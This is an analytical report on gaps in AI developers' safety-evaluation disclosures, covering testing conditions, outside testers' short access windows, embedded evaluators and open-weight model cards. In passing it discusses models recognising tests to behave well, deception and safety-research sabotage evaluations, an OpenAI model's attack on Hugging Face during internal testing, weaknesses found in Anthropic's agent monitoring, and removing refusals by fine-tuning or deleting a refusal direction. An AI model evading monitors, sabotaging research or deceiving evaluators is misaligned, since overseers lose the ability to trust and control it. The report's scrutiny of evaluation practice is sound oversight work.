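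In a separate exercise, Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on how complete the public documentation was for 50 models, using a 100-point scale weighted towards safety. The largest losses were 148 points (74%) for deception, 124 (62%) for hallucination and 116 (58%) for child safety, each out of a possible 200 points across the 50 models. The scores measure whether documentation exists, not how good the tests were. xAI was among the top providers at about 80%, seven months before the Future of Life Institute published a D− for xAI's risk assessment.

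A developer can also document a model well but publish nothing about the product it sells. The AI Agent Index covers 30 prominent agents, which are products that let a model carry out tasks such as browsing, coding or filling in forms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four had their own system card at the end of 2025: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no data from outside testing for 23.

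The researchers found public information for most of the 1,350 facts they looked for. The 198 missing facts were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with other websites and services. Browser agents, which can make purchases and access a user's accounts, had the largest gap, with 64% of the safety information missing. Leon Staufer, who led the work, argued that an agent's planning, tools and memory produce behaviour that tests of the underlying model don't cover. Miles Brundage had made a similar objection when OpenAI referred readers of its o3-pro announcement to the card for o3.

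### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can test for a dangerous capability on a helpful-only version of the model, on the finished product with its safeguards on, or on both. Readers can't infer one result from the other, because the helpful-only result indicates what someone could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model, while the finished-product result indicates how well the safeguards hold.

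Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) illustrated this in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* with four models that are now old. They asked each model weapons-relevant chemistry questions that were mild enough not to trigger a refusal, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often the model complied.

| Model | Chemistry score | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
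| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o looks no worse than o1 if only their chemistry scores are compared. Compliance scores alone make o1 look similar to the two models that know much less chemistry, although a successful jailbreak of o1 would help a poisoner more. Bowen and colleagues had no access to helpful-only versions of the models, so they the used chemistry scores as a substitute. They also call their cut-offs for concern arbitrary. The exercise is useful as a demonstration but shouldn't be used to judge the four models.

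The survey also criticized most companies for reporting only one kind of result. It was already out of date when it was posted in July 2025, since it listed OpenAI's system card for deep research as still promised, though OpenAI had published it in February. Practice has improved since then. By June 2026, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were all reporting tests on helpful-only versions of their models, according to the Future of Life Institute, and OpenAI was giving outside testers versions with fewer refusals.

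Anthropic published no hacking scores for Fable 5.1, so readers have to use tests of its filters to infer how much the model would help a hacker.

### How hard the developer tried

A model may score low because it can't do the task or because the tester didn't elicit its best performance. Readers can't tell which unless the report describes the test conditions. Developers mostly use these scores to argue that a model is below a threshold, so weak elicitation favors their argument.

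The index shows that nine companies disclosed very different amounts about elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each described several methods, such as giving the model tools or letting it try many times. For one hacking benchmark, Meta specified that it allowed Muse Spark up to 30 attempts at each problem and up to 100 submitted answers. xAI disclosed only that it had removed safeguards for its capability tests. The index found nothing on elicitation from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

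Giving a model more computing time doesn't always raise its score, which is another reason to publish the test conditions. Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on hacking tests in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing time, than without it. If Google had reported only the Deep Think result, readers would have underestimated the model. Meta ran its most sensitive biology tests on an isolated computer cluster with no outside tools, and treated the results as a lower bound. This setup limits the tests, but readers at least know that the scores probably understate what the model can do.

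Published results often omit even the basic settings needed to repeat a test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, assembled about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, they couldn't find all of these settings, which include the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) and the maximum length of an answer. They also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

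The settings can change scores considerably. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5%, the researchers' warning level. The collection covers benchmarks of every kind, so these figures describe reporting across the whole field, not dangerous capability tests in particular.

### Sample questions and human baselines

Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for facts or for reasoning and planning. The difference matters because a model that recites textbook facts adds little to what a determined person could already find, while one that can plan what to do after an experiment fails might add a lot. Publishing even one sample question would have made this much clearer.

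Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that it was better than the older models, but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's chart, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and scored about the same on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test.

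In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a reader would have thought that OpenAI's models had made no progress in virology. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in the format it recommends, where they have to pick every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio hadn't yet published that recommendation when OpenAI wrote its report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for the choice, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might be hiding a difference.

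### The same score with and without its context

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 45% on 200 questions about fixing failed virus experiments and concludes that the model is safely below its threshold for biological weapons.

Readers can conclude almost nothing from the score alone. Although it seems low, the questions might be so hard that nobody does better. Even if the developer adds that specialists averaged 50% on the same questions in the same format, the model might be as good as the specialists, because with 200 questions the margin of error on its score is about seven percentage points either way.

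Next, the developer explains that it tested the model with refusals switched on and marked every refusal as wrong. The model refused 60 questions and got 90 of the other 140 right, or 64%. Its true score is therefore between 45%, if it would have got all 60 refused questions wrong, and 75%, if it would have got them all right. Most of that range is above the specialists' average. The model may well have expert knowledge, and the refusals are probably the main thing keeping that knowledge from users.

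The developer might instead have used a helpful-only version with search tools, given it ten attempts at each question, and counted a question as right if any attempt succeeded. In that case, 45% would be close to the best the model can do, and the developer's conclusion would look much stronger.

| What the report gives | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| 45% | Very little |
| 45%; specialists average 50% | The model may be about as good as a specialist |
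| The same, with refusals on and counted as wrong | The model may know more than a specialist, and safety depends on the refusals |
| The same, with a helpful-only version, tools and ten attempts | The model is probably weaker than a specialist |

The developer could have written the same sentence about a 45% score under the conditions in any row, but only those in the last row would have justified its confidence.

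### Uplift trials

Even a well-documented test does not show whether the model would help a real person do harm. Written questions test little of the practical skill that laboratory work needs, so a high score might exaggerate the danger. An uplift trial measures the help directly by comparing people who use the model with people who work without it.

The index found no uplift trial in the current reports on any of the nine flagship models, though some of the companies had run or taken part in trials before. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4.6 in which biologists with PhDs had to work out, step by step, how to reconstruct a difficult virus. The index found no mention of a randomised trial from OpenAI since its GPT-5 card. Panoplia Laboratories ran a trial in which novices did physical laboratory work, some with help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others with only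 the internet.

Developers have a reasonable excuse, because a laboratory trial can take longer than the gap between two releases, so its results will often concern an older model. But a developer could cite the old trial and explain how much the new model's scores differ on tests given to both models. It should also state what it left out. Anthropic's general description of its risk assessments lists uplift trials among the methods, although Anthropic ran none for Opus 4.7.

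Expert exercises aren't a full substitute for trials that include a control group working without the model. In the crop-disease exercise in Anthropic's September 2026 card, all five teams used the model, so the exercise could compare specialists with generalists but couldn't measure how much the model helped either group.

### Independent review of the developer's own tests

Unlike an outside tester, who runs their own tests on a model, an independent reviewer checks the developer's tests by reading the logs, confirming the reported figures, and judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The index found no such review for any of the nine flagship models it checked, as of its cut-off date of 3 June 2026.

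Without a review, a reader has to trust that the developer ran the tests as described and copied the results correctly. A reviewer with access to the logs might have caught honest mistakes before publication, such as OpenAI's misconfigured health test for GPT-6 Astra or the contradiction in Anthropic's September card about which version it had tested. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 won't replace such a review, because they check compliance and not the quality of the tests.

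For readers to check an evaluation, the evaluators would need to disclose a fair amount about themselves. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies, on how fully they explained their context, using a scale from 0 to 2. Reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what was evaluated, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure only openness, so a report could get full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed it.

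### The version tested and the version released

A published score may come from a version of the model that the public never uses. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai released the same version they had tested in the final round under their safety frameworks. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round, but described all the later changes in the model's documentation. The index could not check any of these accounts.

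Releasing the tested version is the better practice, but a developer's assurance that it did so covers only the final round of testing. Anthropic used several snapshots of Opus 4.7 for its biology tests, and the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's alignment on a checkpoint that Anthropic never released. Z.ai's assurance is of little use on biological risk, because the company published no details of the tests.

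Google's approach leaves more doubt, but its description of the last change helps readers judge whether the old scores still hold. They probably do if the change was to how the model formats its answers, but the hacking scores may not if it was more training on code. How much the description helps depends on whether it is specific enough to tell those cases apart. A developer in Google's position could remove much of the doubt by rerunning its most important tests on the final version.

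Readers need to know which version of a model produced each result, because refusal rates can change completely between versions, as they did in SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. A general statement at the front of a card doesn't provide that information. Some mismatch between the tested and released versions is unavoidable, since a helpful-only version is by design not the one the public gets.

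### The reasons for withholding detail

The most serious reason for leaving out details is that they could help an attacker. Questions about weapons can contain dangerous information, and a full account of elicitation could teach someone how to get more out of the model. Publishing test questions could contaminate later evaluations, because newer models may see the questions in training and remember the answers. Companies may also regard their elicitation methods as commercially valuable.

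Reed and colleagues take these concerns seriously and answer each one. A developer can publish a sample question with the name of the pathogen removed, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. Publishing one question carries far less risk of contaminating training data than publishing the whole test. The developer can also publish the elicitation details that are safe to share and show the rest to an independent body, which then publicly confirms that the work followed good practice. Under STREAM, a developer that withholds a detail for security reasons still gets credit if a third party vouches for it.

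These seem good compromises, and they also show that many omissions have nothing to do with danger or secrecy. It is harmless to report the number of questions in a published test, a margin of error, or an expert score already in the paper that introduced the test. In spring 2025, Google gave margins of error for the virology test but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no margins of error. It is hard to argue that either detail is too sensitive to publish when a competitor has published it.

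Reuel and colleagues heard more ordinary explanations when they interviewed developers for their study of social impacts. One said that companies run social impact evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies leave out environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Others described a shortage of good tests and staff to run them. The interviews were anonymous, weren't meant to be representative and didn't concern weapons, but the same pressures probably affect other parts of a safety report.

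The 2025 version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so it has no rules for uplift trials, red-teaming or hacking tests. Staufer and colleagues propose audit cards, which are broader. With an audit card, a report would state who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access they had, who paid them, and who reviewed the work. Most of this is harmless to publish, evaluators can remain anonymous, and a developer can redact anything harmful. The information would fit in a page or two of an existing system card.

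Software builds evaluation cards from results that are already public, so they don't depend on developers filling in another form. It matches the different names used for the same model or benchmark, and flags missing settings and conflicting scores. This makes omissions much easier to see, but the software can't recover a setting that nobody published. The system also gives no grades, so a developer with many gaps faces no penalty beyond criticism from readers.

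The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends requiring companies to give approved government bodies their results from before and after safeguards are added, with minimum standards for what is released to the public. This would protect hazardous information and trade secrets, but the public would still depend on someone else's judgement of the most important evidence. A public statement from an independent body is a compromise, if the body also discloses what it saw and who paid for the work, which few evaluation reports in the audit-card survey did.

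### Child safety in image and video generators

Safety reports are missing direct tests of whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material, largely because intentionally generating such images is a crime in the United States. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that no standard test set exists either, because accessing the material is illegal. Developers report that they test related but lawful concepts instead, or avoid such testing altogether. Reporting hotlines may hold the material but can't use it to test generators. Law enforcement can, but may lack the money or technical skill to do so.

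A thin section on child safety may therefore reflect the law more than any wish to hide bad results. But the law doesn't explain why developers typically describe their safeguards only in general terms. In OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), on a video generator, the chapters on red-teaming and safety evaluations start on the same page and end by the next. The online version, OpenAI's *Sora 2*, mentions automated systems that scan video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes checking uploads against databases of known abuse images and using a classifier to catch new ones. Readers can't learn from these descriptions how often the filters fail.

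OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes something closer to a useful test. OpenAI ran difficult prompts through the whole safety system to see whether harmful images would get past it, and did several sets of tests on risks involving minors. Such failures do reach the public. In January 2026, after new safeguards appeared on X, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that the group was still finding images, made with xAI's Grok Imagine, of people it suspected were minors.

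In November 2026 OpenAI published a much franker model card for a classifier that detects abuse images and doesn't generate anything. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on material from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that may lawfully hold such images. The card covers the data, the intended use, the known limitations and the trade-off between missed images and false alarms. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), including Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model-card proposal, welcomed it in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*.

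The card also reports that, in testing, the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Readers cannot check whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers publish no cards. Rodriguez and colleagues think that fear of criticism or legal liability is a major obstacle to publishing them. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* adds that this market has very few suppliers, so they have never had to compete on openness as developers of general-purpose models did.

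Publishing its results has made OpenAI look worse than competitors that published nothing. But OpenAI has shown that a company can publish error rates in this area without breaking the law or exposing anyone to the images. The developer of an image generator could work with a similar partner to publish error rates for its own classifiers. Those rates still wouldn't show what the generator could produce if someone got past the classifiers.

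## How much testing do outsiders do before release, and how is it reported?

Outside testers usually get between a few days and three weeks with a new model before its release. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days. The developer chooses the testers and normally has the final say on how its safety report describes their results. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators can see much more, but their work isn't tied to any particular release.

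### From checkpoint to safety report

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, followed a fairly typical schedule with GPT-5 in 2025. It received a first checkpoint on 10 July, tested the model for three weeks and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August with a system card that included a section on METR's evaluation. METR also published a longer report of its own.

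OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report of 1 August. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought such a review was reasonable for a public report that METR hadn't intended as formal oversight.

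Evaluators spend much of their time getting the tests to work. They have to connect the checkpoint to their own software and find out whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a refusal or a bug. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build custom software around the model or rerun tests that failed. They mostly run tests they already have.

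The preliminary findings matter most for safety, because the developer can still act on them. SecureBio's early findings on GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to supply a safer variant before launch. But a new checkpoint also needs testing, and SecureBio had one week between receiving the updated versions and delivering its final report.

Results can also go out of date when the developer keeps improving the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before deployment and later received a newer checkpoint. That checkpoint did better on hacking tests and was the first to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks.

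### Documented testing times

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing times that developers and evaluators published up to April 2026. Chen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked and corrected its work, so some entries could be wrong. Most entries quote the system card or the evaluator's report. Sato's account confirms the date of the interim GPT-5 report, and *Expanding External Access* also gives a testing time of one week for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

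The rows below come from Chen, except the last, which uses the dates in SecureBio's own report. The final column converts each period into weekdays, ignoring public holidays.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Stated time | Weekdays, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
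| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11–15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before launch | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
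| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 26 October to 13 November | 15 |

Seven of the eleven periods last six weekdays or less, and none reaches 20. GPT-5's comes closest, with 20 weekdays between METR's first access and the launch, but METR's evaluation took three weeks, and Chen couldn't tell whether METR kept its access until release day.

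The table covers only cases where someone disclosed how long the tester had. Many cards name an outside tester without giving this, and those periods could be longer or shorter. Other evidence also suggests that testing periods are short. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access more than a few weeks before launch as rare. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given any outside tester. The two visible answers were both "more than two weeks". The next option was "more than three weeks", so neither company reported giving more than three.

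The EU Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks and kinds of test. The AEF-1 standard, from a group of testing organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, says only that 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially new systems. The Code was published in July 2025, after METR had tested GPT-4.5, so the older tests in the table weren't departures from it.

Whether a week is too short depends on the test and the size of the team. SecureBio can give the same set of virology questions to each model, and eight days may be plenty for that. Short access is the biggest problem when a model behaves in a new way and the evaluator needs a new test to find out why. The main argument against longer access is that it may delay releases and takes more of the developer's time to oversee. A developer could avoid some of the delay by sharing earlier checkpoints, but these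 would be less like the final product.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing verdict

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or scheme against their developers, had little time to test Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

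Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic explained in the system card that Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take "a significant amount of time" to develop. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with the same model, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had one week.

Tests for deception are hard to reuse because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Apollo had already raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates. Apollo and the UK institute had little time with that model too, and Anthropic called this "fairly short notice".

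Apollo's name in the Opus 4.6 card is almost no evidence about whether the model is safe. Apollo declined for lack of time, a reason that would have applied equally to a well-behaved model and a deceptive one. Perhaps Apollo would have spoken up if it had seen something blatant, but blatant deception is also what Anthropic's own tests were most likely to catch. The entry is better evidence about Anthropic's process. The company invited an outside tester, but too late for the work the tester thought was needed. To Anthropic's credit, it printed the reason. If it had only listed Apollo as a partner, many readers would have assumed that the model had passed.

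A safety report may also lack an outside tester's verdict for other reasons. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly because it had limited capacity and prioritized a broader pilot with OpenAI. Government testers sometimes keep their conclusions private. The number of outside testers a report names is therefore less important than whether each one reached a conclusion, which checkpoint that conclusion covers, and whether the tester has published anything itself.

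### Access, payment and the final say

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey is the most complete source on the terms under which outsiders test models. Five companies returned it. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and the other four left some questions blank.

OpenAI and one other company each gave at least one evaluator a helpful-only or base version of a model. Google DeepMind instead turned off the filters relevant to each tester's subject, but this leaves the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI also gave the UK AI Security Institute prototype safeguards for GPT-5.5 and internal information about how they worked, to help it look for weaknesses more efficiently.

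A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, may reveal that the model suspected a test, so access to it matters for alignment tests. OpenAI says it shares the chain of thought with evaluators who need it, but access has varied between models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, but the testers had full access to the reasoning only for the Anthropic models, not for GPT-5, which makes the result somewhat weaker for GPT-5.

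All three companies that answered the question about query limits let evaluators send more requests than ordinary customers can, but still capped the number. A cap can affect the result. For example, giving a model ten attempts at each of 200 questions takes 2,000 runs, and an evaluator that can't finish them in its week of testing may have to report the model's first attempt instead of its best.

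Developers can also learn an evaluator's private test questions by logging the requests. Google said it doesn't log them. OpenAI said it will delete the data on request where technically feasible, which may not be the case for some new models.

Developers also differ in how they compensate outside testers. Google pays its testers and says payment never depends on their conclusions. OpenAI gives all its testers free use of its API for their evaluations and doesn't regard this as a financial incentive. It listed only METR and the British and American government institutes as having no financial ties to it. It included Apollo, SecureBio and the security company Irregular only on its list of testers with no governance ties.

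Being paid by the company under test doesn't make a finding wrong, and company auditors are routinely paid this way. Testers may feel more pressure because the developer decides who gets access, and one who embarrasses a company might not be invited back. Readers need to know about such ties, but evaluators themselves have been poor at disclosing them. In the audit-card survey by Staufer and colleagues, all seven reports from METR, Apollo and the UK institute scored zero for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

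On publication, the survey answers were fairly blunt:

| Company | What evaluators may publish | Who controls the safety report's wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tests of the released model, freely; results from before release only with approval | OpenAI has the final say, after showing evaluators its summary to check the facts |
| Anthropic | Findings, after company review and possible redaction | Anthropic wrote its own summary |
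| Google DeepMind | No separate publication mentioned | Google DeepMind publishes a high-level summary and has the final say |

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind often leaves its testers' names out of its documents. Without a tester's name, readers can't look for that tester's own report. In its response to the survey, Google DeepMind did name Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis as among the testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

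A developer's summary can be accurate and still leave out the most worrying paragraph of an evaluator's report, so the report itself is the better source when the evaluator has published it. This doesn't mean that developers rewrite bad results. METR said that OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions, and SecureBio published the low refusal rate it measured for an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

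Even a full and candid outside report doesn't determine whether a model is released. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that testing before release has limited value if evaluators can't verify that a model is safe and the company has no obligation to listen to them. That seems right about accountability but too harsh about the tests themselves, since developers sometimes fix problems that evaluators find.

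### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a nearly finished model can't reveal much about what happened during the months before. Apollo argued this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), and its main example was OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't examine through an API. Outside tests may also come after a company's staff are already using the model widely. Two companies gave clear answers on this in the Future of Life Institute's survey. One had finished outside testing before broad internal use, and the other finished it afterward.

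An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

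In September the heads of both companies promised evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with this access. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine and not to depend on it financially.

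OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations:

- Apollo is examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, and has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
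- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems fair.

### What embedded evaluators may publish

| Arrangement | Team and length | The evaluator may publish | The developer may restrict |
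|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Its risk assessments, and whether redactions affected its findings | Non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Two reports, including what it couldn't assess and how redactions affected it | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A report under its own editorial control, including which requests for access OpenAI refused | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |

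Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can still redact a great deal. In November, METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

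Readers of that assessment know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. They have to trust METR, which is still better than having to trust only Anthropic. An undisclosed redaction is much worse, because readers don't know to lower their confidence.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report a refusal to confirm. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI delay or block publication of the sort of remark that often starts an investigation.

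NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had narrow assignments, that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

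The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce is also unusually open about its other terms. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, though Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

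The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and the Hugging Face attack showed that a model can do serious damage before the public can use it. OpenAI may have good commercial reasons for keeping an unreleased model's abilities secret, but it could allow findings about dangerous behaviour to be published without a description of the model. Under the present terms, such findings would go to the committee but would not be made public.

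Embedded work also follows a different schedule from releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra the day after announcing the four assessors, before Transluce had begun. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. A developer that releases models every few weeks would launch several between reports, so the short test before each release is still needed.

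## Do models with downloadable weights come with safety evaluations?

Some do. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Reflection have each published safety results alongside a model that anyone can download. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have released leading open-weight models without publishing tests for severe risks, as far as the Future of Life Institute could find by June 2026. Governments, competitors and small research groups have since tested some of the open-weight models.

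### What a report on an open-weight model needs to show

Filters can't protect a downloaded model, and users can also remove its refusals. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of harmful requests being answered, until it stops refusing. Another method needs hardly any training. Researchers have found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity, which a user can delete. Thinking Machines, an American developer led by Mira Murati, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals can't serve as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release.

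Refusal scores still matter for the many people who will use the model without modifying it, including businesses that build chatbots on it, but they show little about what a determined attacker could do. To measure that, the developer has to run its dangerous capability evaluations on a helpful-only version.

Even that may understate the risk, because an attacker could also train the model to get better at a dangerous task. Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested for this by fine-tuning the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that this version still didn't reach OpenAI's High capability threshold in either area.

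Filtering the training data is one safeguard that survives a download. If the developer removes documents about weapons, users can't simply re-enable the missing knowledge, though they could try to train the model on it. Thinking Machines points to early experiments in which such filtering lowered scores on tests of harmful capabilities and left unrelated abilities intact. It also warns that a model that reasons well might work out what was removed. A useful report would therefore describe what the developer filtered out.

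The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the American company Reflection filtered the training data for Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data, and plans to add filters for specific harms in future models. So an attacker who removes Beam's refusals probably gets most of what the model could have learned about weapons from its training data.

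### Four nearly empty columns in the index

The Summer 2026 index lists "Not Mentioned" in all five risk areas, from biology and chemistry to manipulation, for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3. For GLM-5, it records Z.ai's assurance about which version it tested and a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can find flaws in real open-source software. Z.ai published the score as a measure of ability, and the Future of Life Institute didn't count it as risk assessment. All four companies got an F in risk assessment.

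DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3 have downloadable weights. Qwen 3.5 Max appears to be available only through an API, since Alibaba publishes weights for much of the Qwen family but has usually not released them for the Max versions. This may be changing, because Reflection counts the newer Qwen 3.8 Max as an open model.

A company with a blank entry may still have tested its model. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't return the institute's survey, where they could have described unpublished work, and Chinese developers give regulators assessments that the public never sees. The entries may also miss some of what these companies have published. Elsewhere in the index, the institute credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about how its models tend to misbehave, yet the misalignment entry for Qwen 3.5 Max is blank. The praise may be for documents on other Qwen models.

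The blanks do show that someone deciding whether to download DeepSeek V4 in June 2026 would have struggled to find any results from DeepSeek on whether the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

### What 500 model cards contain

The index covers only one flagship model per company. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched for safety-related words in the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They drew the words from twelve risk categories defined by NIST, the American standards agency.

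| What the researchers looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
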